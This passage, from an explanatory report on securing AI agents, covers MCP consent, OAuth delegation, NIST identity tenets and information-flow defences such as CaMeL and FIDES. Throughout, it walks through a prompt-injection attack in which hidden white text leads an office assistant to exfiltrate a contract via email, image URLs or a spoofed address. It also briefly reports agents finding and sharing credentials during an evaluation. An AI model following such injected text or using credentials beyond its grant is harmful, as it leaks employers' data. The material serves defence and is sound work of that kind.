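Elicitation lets a server ask the user for more information while it is handling a call. In an example from the Model Context Protocol blog, a server about to delete three files pauses and returns the true-or-false question "Delete 3 files?" The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

A mail server could use the same method to show the employee the address and attachment before sending each message to an outsider. This would be better than the consent page in the step-up, because the server asking the question has the actual message. A server may send such a question only while it is processing a request from the client, so every question traces back to something the user or the agent started. If the white text caused the call, the employee would see a question about a message she had not asked the agent to send.

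But MCP does not require the mail server to request approval, and clients need not support elicitation. The server also depends on the host, because it receives only an answer and cannot verify who gave it. A badly designed host could let the model reply on the employee's behalf, which would defeat the safeguard. A company that wants reliable approval needs to control the host as well as the server.

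### Why roots do not confine a server

A client uses roots to tell a server which directories to work in. According to IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), roots are only advisory and do not restrict the server to those directories. If an employee names a folder called "Price lists" as the root for a file server on her computer, that alone does not stop the server from opening files elsewhere.

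This is because a local server is an ordinary program that opens files through the operating system, which does not check roots. If the program runs under the employee's account, it can generally open any file she can. A malicious or faulty server can therefore read the contract outside the folder, though a well-behaved one stays within it.

The operating system or the service that holds the files has to enforce any real limit on access. The company could run the server in a sandbox that contains only the price lists, or under a separate account without access to the contracts folder. A remote file server can check the token and the requested file for itself.

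The maintainers deprecated roots in the July revision, so new software should not adopt them. They suggest passing the location as a tool argument, as a resource address, or in the server's configuration instead. These methods are tidier, but a server could ignore the location just as it could ignore a root. A model compromised by prompt injection could also supply a different location as the argument, so the server must still check it.

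### What changed after November 2025

Most of the July changes that affect security concern the links between clients, servers and authorisation servers.

| Feature | Revision of 25 November 2025 | Revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Client and server opened a session and referred to it in later requests | Every request stands alone and carries its own details |
| Authorisation code | Clients had no duty to check which authorisation server it came from | Clients MUST check the sender's identifier when the reply includes one |
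| Client credentials | No explicit rule tied them to one authorisation server | Clients bind them to the issuer and register again if the issuer changes |
| On-the-spot registration | A fallback for older systems | Still works, but deprecated in favour of web documents that describe the client |
| Step-up | The server could add existing and related scopes to its request | The server names what the call needs, and the client adds its earlier scopes |
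| Elicitation | Servers were advised to ask only while handling a client's request | Servers must follow that rule |
| Roots | A current feature | Deprecated, but functional for at least a year |

The new check on authorisation codes addresses mix-up attacks, in which a hostile authorisation server tricks a client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. The maintainers consider these attacks more likely with MCP because one client often deals with many servers. Clients compare the identifier in the reply with the one they recorded before consent, and stop if they differ.

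Because the Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-written email, now gives the model an identifier called a handle. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers like this because the model can carry a handle from one tool to another. But the handle is also in the model's context, and the white text could include an instruction to send it to the outsider. The protocol's security advice therefore says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should tie each handle to the user who created it.

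None of these changes makes it harder to inject an instruction, and the consent step still needs a person present. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, the maintainers write that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". An assistant that prepares the summary at six in the morning has nobody to ask for consent. The maintainers say that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens without asking the user again.

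The protocol's maintainers have already finished an extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that moves the decision about access to a company's administrators. Administrators grant access to MCP servers centrally, and employees find the servers connected when they first log in, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The maintainers aim to release the next revision on 30 March 2027, and one of their priorities for it is to let agents reach servers under their own identity or with authority delegated by a user.

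## How is authority passed from a person to an agent, and on to other agents?

An employee can give an agent her password, or an authorisation server can issue the agent a token that identifies both the employee and the agent and covers only part of her access. Finished standards support such tokens for a single agent, but the specifications for passing authority through several agents are less complete. No token can show whether an action serves the employee's purpose.

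### The shortcuts NIST criticised

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026, criticises four common ways of giving agents access to company systems.

*Shared passwords.* If the office assistant logs in with the employee's password, the mail server's log shows only her name. If the contract is sent outside the company, investigators cannot tell from the log whether she or the assistant sent it. The company also cannot give the assistant less access than she has, or lock it out without locking her out. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, includes reports of this practice from members of its drafting group. They report that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that assistants at private equity firms use partners' logins to research acquisitions.

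An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to a service in place of a password. It does not prove who is presenting it, so the service cannot distinguish the assistant from a thief, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers. A long-lived token may carry scopes that limit access, but a thief can use it just as easily. Developers often leave keys and tokens in settings files and logs. The OpenID Foundation found tokens with four-month lifetimes in working systems, and recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes. In March 2026, companies still had to use API keys for direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

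Many companies grant access by job, and employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs. NIST warns that modern protocols do not solve this problem, because a company can put a broad role into a well-designed token. The company then knows what the agent could access but cannot limit the agent to what its task requires. An agent may try several ways to reach its goal, including using credentials that someone left unsecured. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents found working credentials during a security evaluation and shared what they learned with one another.

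An agent that runs on the employee's computer under her account can open whatever she can, and the operating system treats its actions as hers. The company may not know the agent exists. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox or inside hardened software that limits them from the start.

### Identifying the agent

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a rule for choosing an agent's identity. Every agent gets its own identity. An agent that works for the business, such as by sorting support tickets from all customers, needs only that identity. When an agent does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

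If *U* is everything the employee may do and *A* is everything the assistant may do, then the assistant may do only what is in both sets, *U* ∩ *A*, when it acts on her behalf. This rule would have protected the firewall logs in the patching agent scenario, because the insider who asked for the clean-up had no permission to delete them. It would not protect the contract if the employee and the assistant may both read contracts and send mail.

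To apply the rule, a service needs reliable proof of which program is calling. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) provides this proof by giving each workload, or running piece of software, a name such as `spiffe://company.example/office-assistant` and a cryptographic credential that proves the name. SPIRE, the software that commonly issues these credentials, first examines the program and the machine it is running on, so the developer does not need to put a password in a settings file. The credentials can expire quickly because SPIRE renews them automatically.

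Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends the idea to software that makes calls across several systems, such as two cloud providers that issue identities in different ways. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also maintains OAuth, has a working group writing the WIMSE specifications.

A workload identity establishes which program is running but gives little indication of how it will behave. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents can share a model but act very differently because their developers gave them different instructions, and that existing identity frameworks cannot record this difference. An attacker might therefore be able to change the assistant's standing instructions without changing its identity. Biometric Update describes a slower version of the problem as "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its authorisation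 stays the same.

### Naming both parties in one token

OAuth Token Exchange lets a program exchange one token for another. The assistant sends the authorisation server a token that represents the employee, along with proof of its own identity. The server returns a new token that names the employee in the subject field, `sub`, and the assistant in the actor field, `act`. The mail server can then check both parties' permissions and log both names.

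Token Exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the employee. A company that uses this form could end up with logs as uninformative as those from a shared password. To keep both the employee's and the agent's identities visible, it has to choose delegation.

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) allow more precise permissions than a scope such as `mail:send`, which covers every recipient. With RAR, a program sends a structured description of the access it is requesting, such as permission to send one message to a named customer with a particular file attached. The authorisation server can show these details to the employee and copy them into the token. RAR supplies only the format, so the company's mail server must be programmed to interpret the fields and refuse a message that does not match them.

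*Tokens that a thief cannot use.* Because an ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a secret key:

1. The assistant creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With each request, the assistant uses its private key to sign a short proof that covers the request's address, the time and the token.
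4. The server accepts the request only if the signature matches the fingerprint.

DPoP requires each request to carry a signature, which someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce. It does not stop an attack that hides instructions in white text, because the hijacked assistant signs its requests with the correct key.

A company can also keep credentials away from the agent by having a proxy add them to each outgoing call. Thakker recommends this but warns in Help Net Security that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is itself a confused deputy. The proxy must check which agent is calling and whether that agent may contact the destination. He also advises companies to check what else an agent stores with a short-lived token, because a refresh token in the same place undoes the benefit of the short lifetime.

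If the mail server, file server and calendar each keep their own access rules, the company must change all three whenever it changes a policy. AuthZEN's Authorization API gives them a common way to consult a policy engine, ordinary software that decides by fixed rules, so the company can keep its rules in one place. A server sends the engine the subject, action, resource and any relevant context, and receives a decision to allow or refuse the request. AuthZEN does not determine what the rules should be, so if they are careless, all three servers would still enforce them.

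| Specification | Problem it solves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Proving which program is calling | Published by an open-source project and in use |
| WIMSE | Proving this across several systems | In development; NIST called it emerging in August 2026 |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Recording who acts for whom | Finished IETF standard, RFC 8693 (2020) |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describing access more precisely than a scope can | Finished IETF standard, RFC 9396 (2023) |
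| DPoP | Stopping a thief from using a stolen token | Finished IETF standard, RFC 9449 (2023) |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying limits and context along a chain of calls | IETF draft, still in development in March 2026 according to the OpenID Foundation |
| AuthZEN Authorization API | Letting many services consult one policy engine | Finished OpenID Foundation specification, version 1.0 (2026) |

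The products a company uses may not support a standard even after it is finished. DPoP has been complete since 2023, but the extension that would bring it to the Model Context Protocol was still a draft in March 2026.

### One delegation, three tokens

Suppose the sales department runs a pricing agent that selects the price list for each customer. A customer asks for current prices, and the employee tells the office assistant to reply. The assistant calls the pricing agent, which fetches that customer's list from the file server. The table shows one way to divide the authority, using the mechanisms above.

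| Contents | Token 1, held by the assistant | Token 2, for calling the pricing agent | Token 3, for calling the file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (`sub`) | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Current actor (`act`) | Office assistant | Office assistant | Pricing agent |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Office assistant |
| Where the token works (`aud`) | The company's authorisation server | Pricing agent | File server |
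| Permission | Find this customer's price list and send the customer one reply | Find this customer's price list | Read one file |
| Key that must sign | The assistant's | The assistant's | The pricing agent's |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

The employee signs in and approves the task, and the authorisation server issues the first token. The assistant can use this token only by exchanging it for tokens with narrower uses.

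When the assistant asks for a token to present to the pricing agent, the server removes the permission to send mail, because finding a price list does not require it. The pricing agent then determines that the customer buys wholesale and exchanges the token it received for one that gives access to only the wholesale list. Meanwhile, the assistant exchanges its original token for one that allows a single reply through the mail server.

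If the customer's message contains a request for the contract hidden in white text, the assistant may pass it on. The pricing agent may follow it, since it is also a language model reading hostile text. But the authorisation server will not exchange a permission to find a price list for a permission to open a contract, and neither agent can change that decision.

The protection depends on how the company configures the exchange, because RFC 8693 does not require each new token to carry less authority than the last. The standard also requires the file server to base its decision on the employee, the current actor and the token's other main contents, and to treat the earlier actor as information only. The file server therefore cannot make up for a careless exchange by refusing the pricing agent merely because a less trusted assistant called it.

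The pricing agent must also use the token it received. If it has permanent access to the whole sales folder, it can ignore the token and fetch the contract under its own authority. The file server would receive an authorised request from the pricing agent that doesn't identify the employee or the assistant. The OpenID Foundation describes this loss of information in a longer chain, from a person through a personal agent and a specialised agent to an outside service. It considers existing token formats poor at recording how authority was passed along such a chain.

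### Where authority should narrow

The OpenID Foundation recommends reducing authority at every step, so that no agent has more authority than the person or agent that called it. For a chain of two agents, the resulting permissions are *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *T*, where *U* is the user's permissions, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the agents' permissions, and *T* is what the task needs. Adding another agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A system that combines permissions instead is dangerous. If one agent can read email and another can make payments, anyone who can impersonate both can read the email and make payments.

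Strict narrowing does not suit every task. To choose the right price list, the pricing agent might need sales records that the employee is not allowed to see. Hardy's compiler was in the same position with its usage statistics. The pricing agent can consult the records under its own identity, but it then holds both its own authority and the employee's, and must not use the wrong one for the employee's request. The company could reduce the risk by putting the lookup in a small conventional program that returns only the name of a price list.

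Transaction Tokens are meant to make it easier to narrow authority inside one organisation. When a request enters the organisation's systems, a central service issues a short-lived, signed token that records who made the request and what it is for. Each program passes the token along with its call, so a program further down the chain can compare the call it receives with the original request. Today an organisation can do something similar with Token Exchange, but it has to design the records and rules itself.

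A chain also makes auditing harder. The foundation wants companies to log enough to reconstruct what happened: who issued each token, which agent received it, whose request started the chain, what the token allowed and for how long, any reduction in permissions along the way, and the final decision. These logs matter more when tokens are short-lived, because the tokens will have expired by the time anyone investigates.

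Companies need a way to stop an agent before its tokens expire. The foundation recommends that they be able to revoke one agent's identity immediately, without affecting the employee or other agents. A server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will not detect the revocation, so it must also check with the issuer that the token is still valid. This check delays every call, and companies may avoid it by accepting the risk that a revoked token still works for up to a minute.

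OAuth offers less help when an agent serves a group, because it assumes that one person grants access to one program. The foundation gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel whose twelve members have different permissions. If the agent uses only the permissions they all share, one new member with little access can make it almost useless. If it uses every permission that any member has, a junior employee can use it to get a file that only the finance director may open. Current frameworks have no method for combining the permissions of several people.

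### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project on identity for agents and asked the public what it should cover. Their questions concern identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection, including how to prevent injection and how to limit its effects after it happens.

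Some information becomes sensitive only when combined. An employee might have permission to read each of several files, but an agent's summary of them could reveal something she should not know. Conventional access rules check the files one at a time, so Booth and colleagues ask how a system could check whether she may see the summary.

The paper names MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE with SPIRE, and three other technologies for possible use. OpenID Connect adds sign-in to OAuth. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) creates, updates and removes identities across many services, which would help a company remove a retired agent's identities. Next Generation Access Control represents users, resources and rules as a graph, and can change permissions in response to events. The August post added RAR, DPoP, Transaction Tokens and AuthZEN to the discussion.

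None of these technologies answers the paper's question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. The OpenID Foundation proposes "zero standing privilege", under which an agent starts with no permissions, gets a narrow one when it needs it, and loses it when the task ends. Nobody then has to predict every action before the agent is deployed, because the authorisation server receives the exact request when the agent makes it.

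But a person or system must still decide whether the request belongs to the task. The office assistant may request the contract because the employee needs it or because of instructions in the white text, and the two requests may be identical. If the authorisation server grants every request, temporary permissions only limit how long the attacker has access. The method works best where the company can state in advance what each kind of task may involve, which again requires some prediction.

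SpruceID, a digital identity firm, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that work like Hardy's capabilities. An agent could not use a credential for one price list to open a contract, but a person or program would still have to choose which credential to give the agent.

The NCCoE received about 650 responses to the concept paper, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, reported that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt or replace existing standards, and that more favoured adapting them. The project now takes comments continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

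### External agents

Booth and colleagues limited the initial project to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. They excluded external agents from untrusted sources, but said later work might cover agents that face the public or belong to individuals. This exclusion does not rule out the attack on the office assistant, because the assistant belongs to the company and the stranger's email is untrusted data rather than an agent.

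It leaves out the case in which the customer also has an agent. If that agent asks the company's assistant for a discount, the company has no registry entry for it and may not know whose authority it has. It can even be hard to tell that it is an agent. As NIST acknowledged in August, an agent that uses a customer's password looks like the customer.

The NCCoE has since decided to study consumer uses as well as enterprise ones, which will raise some of these problems. The OpenID Foundation argues that agents from different organisations need a shared way to establish whose credentials to trust, and offers its own OpenID Federation standard as one solution. Under that standard, recognised authorities publish signed information about the organisations they vouch for, so a company does not have to exchange keys individually with every customer's supplier. However, a trusted issuer can still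 correctly vouch for an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

### The ten design tenets

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, wrote them with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses them into the following requirements:

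- An agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- The organisation can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- A person becomes involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record shows what the agent did, and the agent cannot alter it.

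The separation between rules and decisions matters most for prompt injection. The white text can change what the assistant tries to do, but it should not be able to change the policy engine's decision. The tenets also call for deterministic access decisions, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same result. A second language model acting as a guard would not reliably meet that requirement.

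NIST expects organisations to combine the tenets. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions together. In the pricing agent example, a token that correctly identified everyone would still expose the contract if its permissions were too broad. A narrow token would also give little protection if the pricing agent could fall back on permanent access.

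NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans to test what is possible in enterprise and consumer demonstrations, then publish a practice guide with architectures and build details. Until then, the tenets describe a goal, and an assessor would need more specific requirements to judge whether a company had reached it.

### Does identity establish purpose?

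Several readers commented on NIST's August post that identity does not go far enough. One argued that every agent in a chain can be known, and every permission valid, while the work drifts from what the person originally authorised. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity firm iProov, raised a similar concern at an industry conference, that an agent may prove it has a valid login without anyone having verified what its user intended.

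The objection is correct about the office assistant. Suppose the white text contains an instruction to include another customer's discount in the reply, and the assistant has seen that discount in the inbox. The token correctly identifies the employee and the assistant, the recipient is the right customer, and the attachment is the right price list, but the employee never asked the assistant to share the discount.

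NIST presents identity as a foundation for other safeguards, so the objection does not refute its case. To check an action against what the employee authorised, a system must know that the authorisation came from her. Narrower permissions can also make the check reflect part of her purpose. A token that allows one reply to one customer blocks far more unwanted actions than a general permission to send mail, and a fixed reply template would also block the discount.

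Each such improvement requires someone to express the purpose in terms that ordinary software can test. This is easy for a recipient or a file but much harder for a paragraph of free text. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a hijacked agent could present the attacker's purpose as the employee's. A statement of purpose is more useful if the employee approves it before the assistant reads the customer's message and the authorisation server stores it where the model cannot rewrite it.

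## Can an injected agent do harm with permissions it is allowed to have?

Yes, an injected agent can leak a document through a series of calls that its permissions allow, because tokens and scopes control what it may open or use but not where the contents go afterwards. Researchers have built systems that control where the contents go, and these stop nearly every attack in standard tests. The strictest ones also keep the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks.

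### Three permitted calls

A colleague in finance emails an employee to ask when the contract with the firm's largest customer ends. The employee tells the AI office assistant to look up the date and reply. The company has followed the advice on least privilege, so the assistant has three short-lived tokens: one for reading her inbox, one for opening only that contract, and one for sending mail in her name.

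The outsider's message is in the inbox too. If the model follows the white text, the assistant makes three calls:

1. It reads the morning's messages.
2. It opens the contract.
3. It sends the text of the contract to the outsider.

Each server checks the token it receives and allows the call. The reply to the colleague would require the same three calls in the same order, and only the recipient and text of the last call would differ.

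A token based on Rich Authorization Requests could name the colleague as the only permitted recipient, which would stop this theft. But somebody would have to know the recipient before the assistant started, and the token still would not restrict what the message contained.

### Limiting where information goes

Access control has no further effect once the assistant has opened the contract. Information-flow control, the aim of AC-4, governs where the contents may go after that. Software has to label the data and keep the labels attached as it moves, so that the control covers copies and paraphrases as well as the file itself.

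*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that can label each piece of data with who may read it and who could have written it. When the system combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result (the intersection of the two sets of readers), and anyone who could have written either could have influenced it (the union of the two sets of writers). The table applies these rules to the finance question.

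| Data | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Employee, colleague, lawyer | Lawyer |
| The colleague's question | Employee, colleague | Colleague |
| The outsider's message | Employee, outsider | Outsider |
| Text based on the contract and the question | Employee, colleague | Lawyer, colleague |
| Text based on all three | Employee | Lawyer, colleague, outsider |

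The assistant's calls must then follow two rules. The assistant may send information only to people allowed to read it, and it may take a consequential action only if no untrusted person could have influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues note that the first rule alone does not prevent an injection, though it limits what the attacker can obtain. Deleting a file because of an injected instruction, for example, would break only the second rule.

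Under these rules, the assistant cannot send the contract to the outsider, but it cannot answer the colleague either. The model has read all three texts in one context, so anything it writes gets the labels in the last row. Most of the designs below try to keep the outsider's message from affecting the labels on everything else.

### The lethal trifecta

A company can avoid labels by keeping certain abilities apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. One server for the code-hosting site GitHub had all three. It could read public issues that anyone might have written, open private code repositories, and publish their contents through pull requests (proposed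 changes to code).

The office assistant has all three as soon as it can send mail. Its inbox holds private data and untrusted content together, so the company can't easily remove one and keep the other. The practical choice is to remove external communication. The assistant could still summarise mail and draft the reply to finance, but the employee would have to send every message herself.

Removing the tool for sending mail may not be enough, because, as Willison points out, an agent can also send data out by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click. The white text could make the assistant add an image to its summary and put the contract's price in the image's address. If the summary window loads the image automatically, the attacker's web server receives the price. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route out, but a vendor cannot do that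 for customers who combine tools from several suppliers. Willison advises those customers to avoid the combination.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

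Under the Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties should not operate without supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than the third ability in Willison's lethal trifecta. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can delete company files breaks the Rule of Two even if it has no way to send anything out, although it does not have the lethal trifecta.

Meta's example is an email bot much like the office assistant. Each of Meta's three ways to protect the bot has a different drawback for the employee.

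| Property removed | What the assistant may do | Why the theft fails | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders | The white text never enters the context | Summaries and replies for new customers |
| B | Answer public enquiries without private data | It cannot open the contract | Help with her own inbox, and the answer for finance |
| C | Send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The message to the outsider does not go out | Time spent checking each reply to an outsider |

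The third option suits the finance question well because the colleague is a trusted recipient and the assistant can answer alone. The first option relies on trusted senders, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's account would get past it.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change blocks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. This takes more care than a fixed configuration, because a hostile web page may still be in the agent's context after the switch.

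Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not expect it to prevent every harm. An assistant can write a misleading summary without any of the abilities in C, and one without B could still send spam in the company's name. Like the trifecta, the rule applies to the whole session, so it either stops both the reply to finance and the theft or sends both for approval.

### Policy engines that refuse by default

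A policy engine can be more selective because it checks each call. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) released one for general use on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts calls between the agent and its tools. AWS explains that once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule expressly allows, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

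Rules can depend on a call's arguments as well as on the tool. A sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows a refund only if the user is John and the amount is less than $500. A rule for the office assistant could allow outgoing mail only to addresses inside the company. That rule would allow the reply to finance and block the message to the outsider, whatever instructions the white text contained.

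But the assistant also has to answer customers, so the company would soon add their addresses to the permitted recipients. An attacker who is a customer could then receive the contract, because a rule on recipients does not restrict the content of a message. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) makes the general point that enforcement depends on the information available at a checkpoint. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same weakness in sandboxes, where an injected agent can put sensitive data into a plausible message if the sandbox permits email.

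The gateway also covers only the calls that pass through it. A tool that runs code and can reach the internet directly would bypass the policy.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) adds two protections to a policy engine. The first ties each approval to one exact request. A trusted program computes a cryptographic code from the recipient, the document, the user and the other details of the request, and the engine approves that code. A separate executor, the only component that can send mail, computes the code again before it acts. If anyone has changed the recipient since the approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses to send the mail.

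SecureClaw's second protection keeps the full document away from the model. When the assistant opens the contract, it receives a reference number and a short summary, and only the executor can exchange the number for the document. The assistant could answer finance if the summary included the end date. An injected assistant could still leak the summary or ask the executor to send the whole document, so the policy on recipients must be right.

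### Separate models for planning and reading

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and chooses the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so if instructions hidden in the text deceive it, it cannot act on them.

The split still leaves a gap, because the quarantined model's answers become arguments in later calls. If the planner needs the colleague's address and the quarantined model returns the outsider's, an otherwise reasonable step in the plan sends the reply to the wrong person.

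Google DeepMind's CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning, 2025) closes this gap by labelling each value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design in detail. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and attaches the labels. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that examines the call's arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

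For the finance question, the planning model might write this program:

```
messages = read_inbox(today)
asker    = ask_reader("Who in finance asked about the contract?", messages)
contract = open_file("largest-customer-contract")
end_date = ask_reader("On what date does this contract end?", contract)
send_email(to=asker, body=end_date)
```

Assume that the company's policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to be someone who may read the body.

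1. The planning model writes the program from the employee's request alone. It has not seen the inbox, so the white text cannot add a step such as "send the contract".
2. The interpreter reads the inbox and labels the messages as coming from outside sources.
3. The reading model looks for the colleague's address. The outsider has anticipated this, and the white text claims that the finance department has a new address. The reading model believes it and returns the outsider's address, which the interpreter labels as derived from the messages.
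4. The interpreter opens the contract and records that the employee, the colleague and the lawyer may read it.
5. The reading model receives only the contract and returns the end date. The date inherits the contract's readers.
6. Before sending, the policy function compares the recipient with the date's readers. The outsider is not among them, so the interpreter refuses the call.

Without the white text, step 3 would have produced the colleague's address and step 6 would have allowed the reply. Even without the check in step 6, the outsider would have received a date and not the contract, because the program never sends anything else.

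A stricter policy might allow only recipient addresses from a trusted source. It would also block the genuine reply, because the program takes the colleague's address from the inbox. The employee would have to include the address in her request.

A program can leak information without copying it. Suppose a program sends a customer one standard message if a contract contains a penalty clause and another if it does not. Neither message contains text from the contract, but the customer can tell whether the clause exists from which message arrives. Software engineers call this an implicit flow. CaMeL's strict mode tracks these flows by treating whatever happens inside each branch of a conditional as dependent on the condition.

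### Checking the plan and limiting the answers

CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring approval before isolating a computer from the network. The interpreter may also run a long program before reaching a call it must refuse. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses both problems by mapping the program's possible paths and checking them all against the rules before the program runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries again. In a test built around whole-task rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team designed the test to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows a difference in scope more than in quality.

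Costa and colleagues took a different approach in their Microsoft system, FIDES. Its planner works step by step, like an ordinary agent, but the software hides untrusted results from it. The planner receives only a variable name, such as "email 1 body", which it can pass to a tool. The hidden text therefore doesn't affect the labels on the planner's context.

When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little for a new instruction. The office assistant could ask whether a message requests a contract date, a price list or neither. The outsider could make the quarantined model choose the wrong option but could not add "send me the contract" to the list. The company would have to decide which options are harmless enough to let an outsider choose. Costa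 and colleagues describe this restriction but did not use it in the tests below.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Each setting has its own list of attacker's goals, and pairing every task with every goal in its setting gives 629 attack cases. In the banking setting, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill from a file while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The framework checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards to see who succeeded, rather than using a language model as judge, because an injection might deceive the judge too.

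The table shows results for three defences. The completion rates come from runs without attacks, so any fall is a cost to honest users.

| Defence | Model | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 cases, then 0 | About 84%, then 50% | Costa and colleagues |
| Progent, a policy engine | GPT-4o | 39.9%, then 1.0% | 79.4%, then 76.3% | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* |
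| SecureClaw | GPT-4o mini | 31.5%, then 0.6% | 70.1%, then 60.8% | Ma and Schmid |

The completion rates for FIDES are averages over four settings that differ widely. Completion fell from 75% to 59% in the office workspace, but from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking, where many tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. Labels without hiding did worse in banking (37.5%) and worst with Slack, where completion fell from 93.3% to 20%. Completion drops partly because the model has difficulty handling hidden variables. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

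The zero result for FIDES also depends on correct labels. The Microsoft team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company labelling its own mailboxes does not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives CaMeL's completion rate as 77%, but when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks, or 51%. Even with no attack, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked the plans for 17 tasks. For another 22, both allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably reduce that number.

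CaMeL's security depends on its policies as much as on its separation of models. In reruns of CaMeL reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with planted data. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time in CaMeL's normal mode and never in its strict mode. According to the paper, strict mode held because its tracking was correct and its policies were precise, but complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

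### Tasks that change along the way

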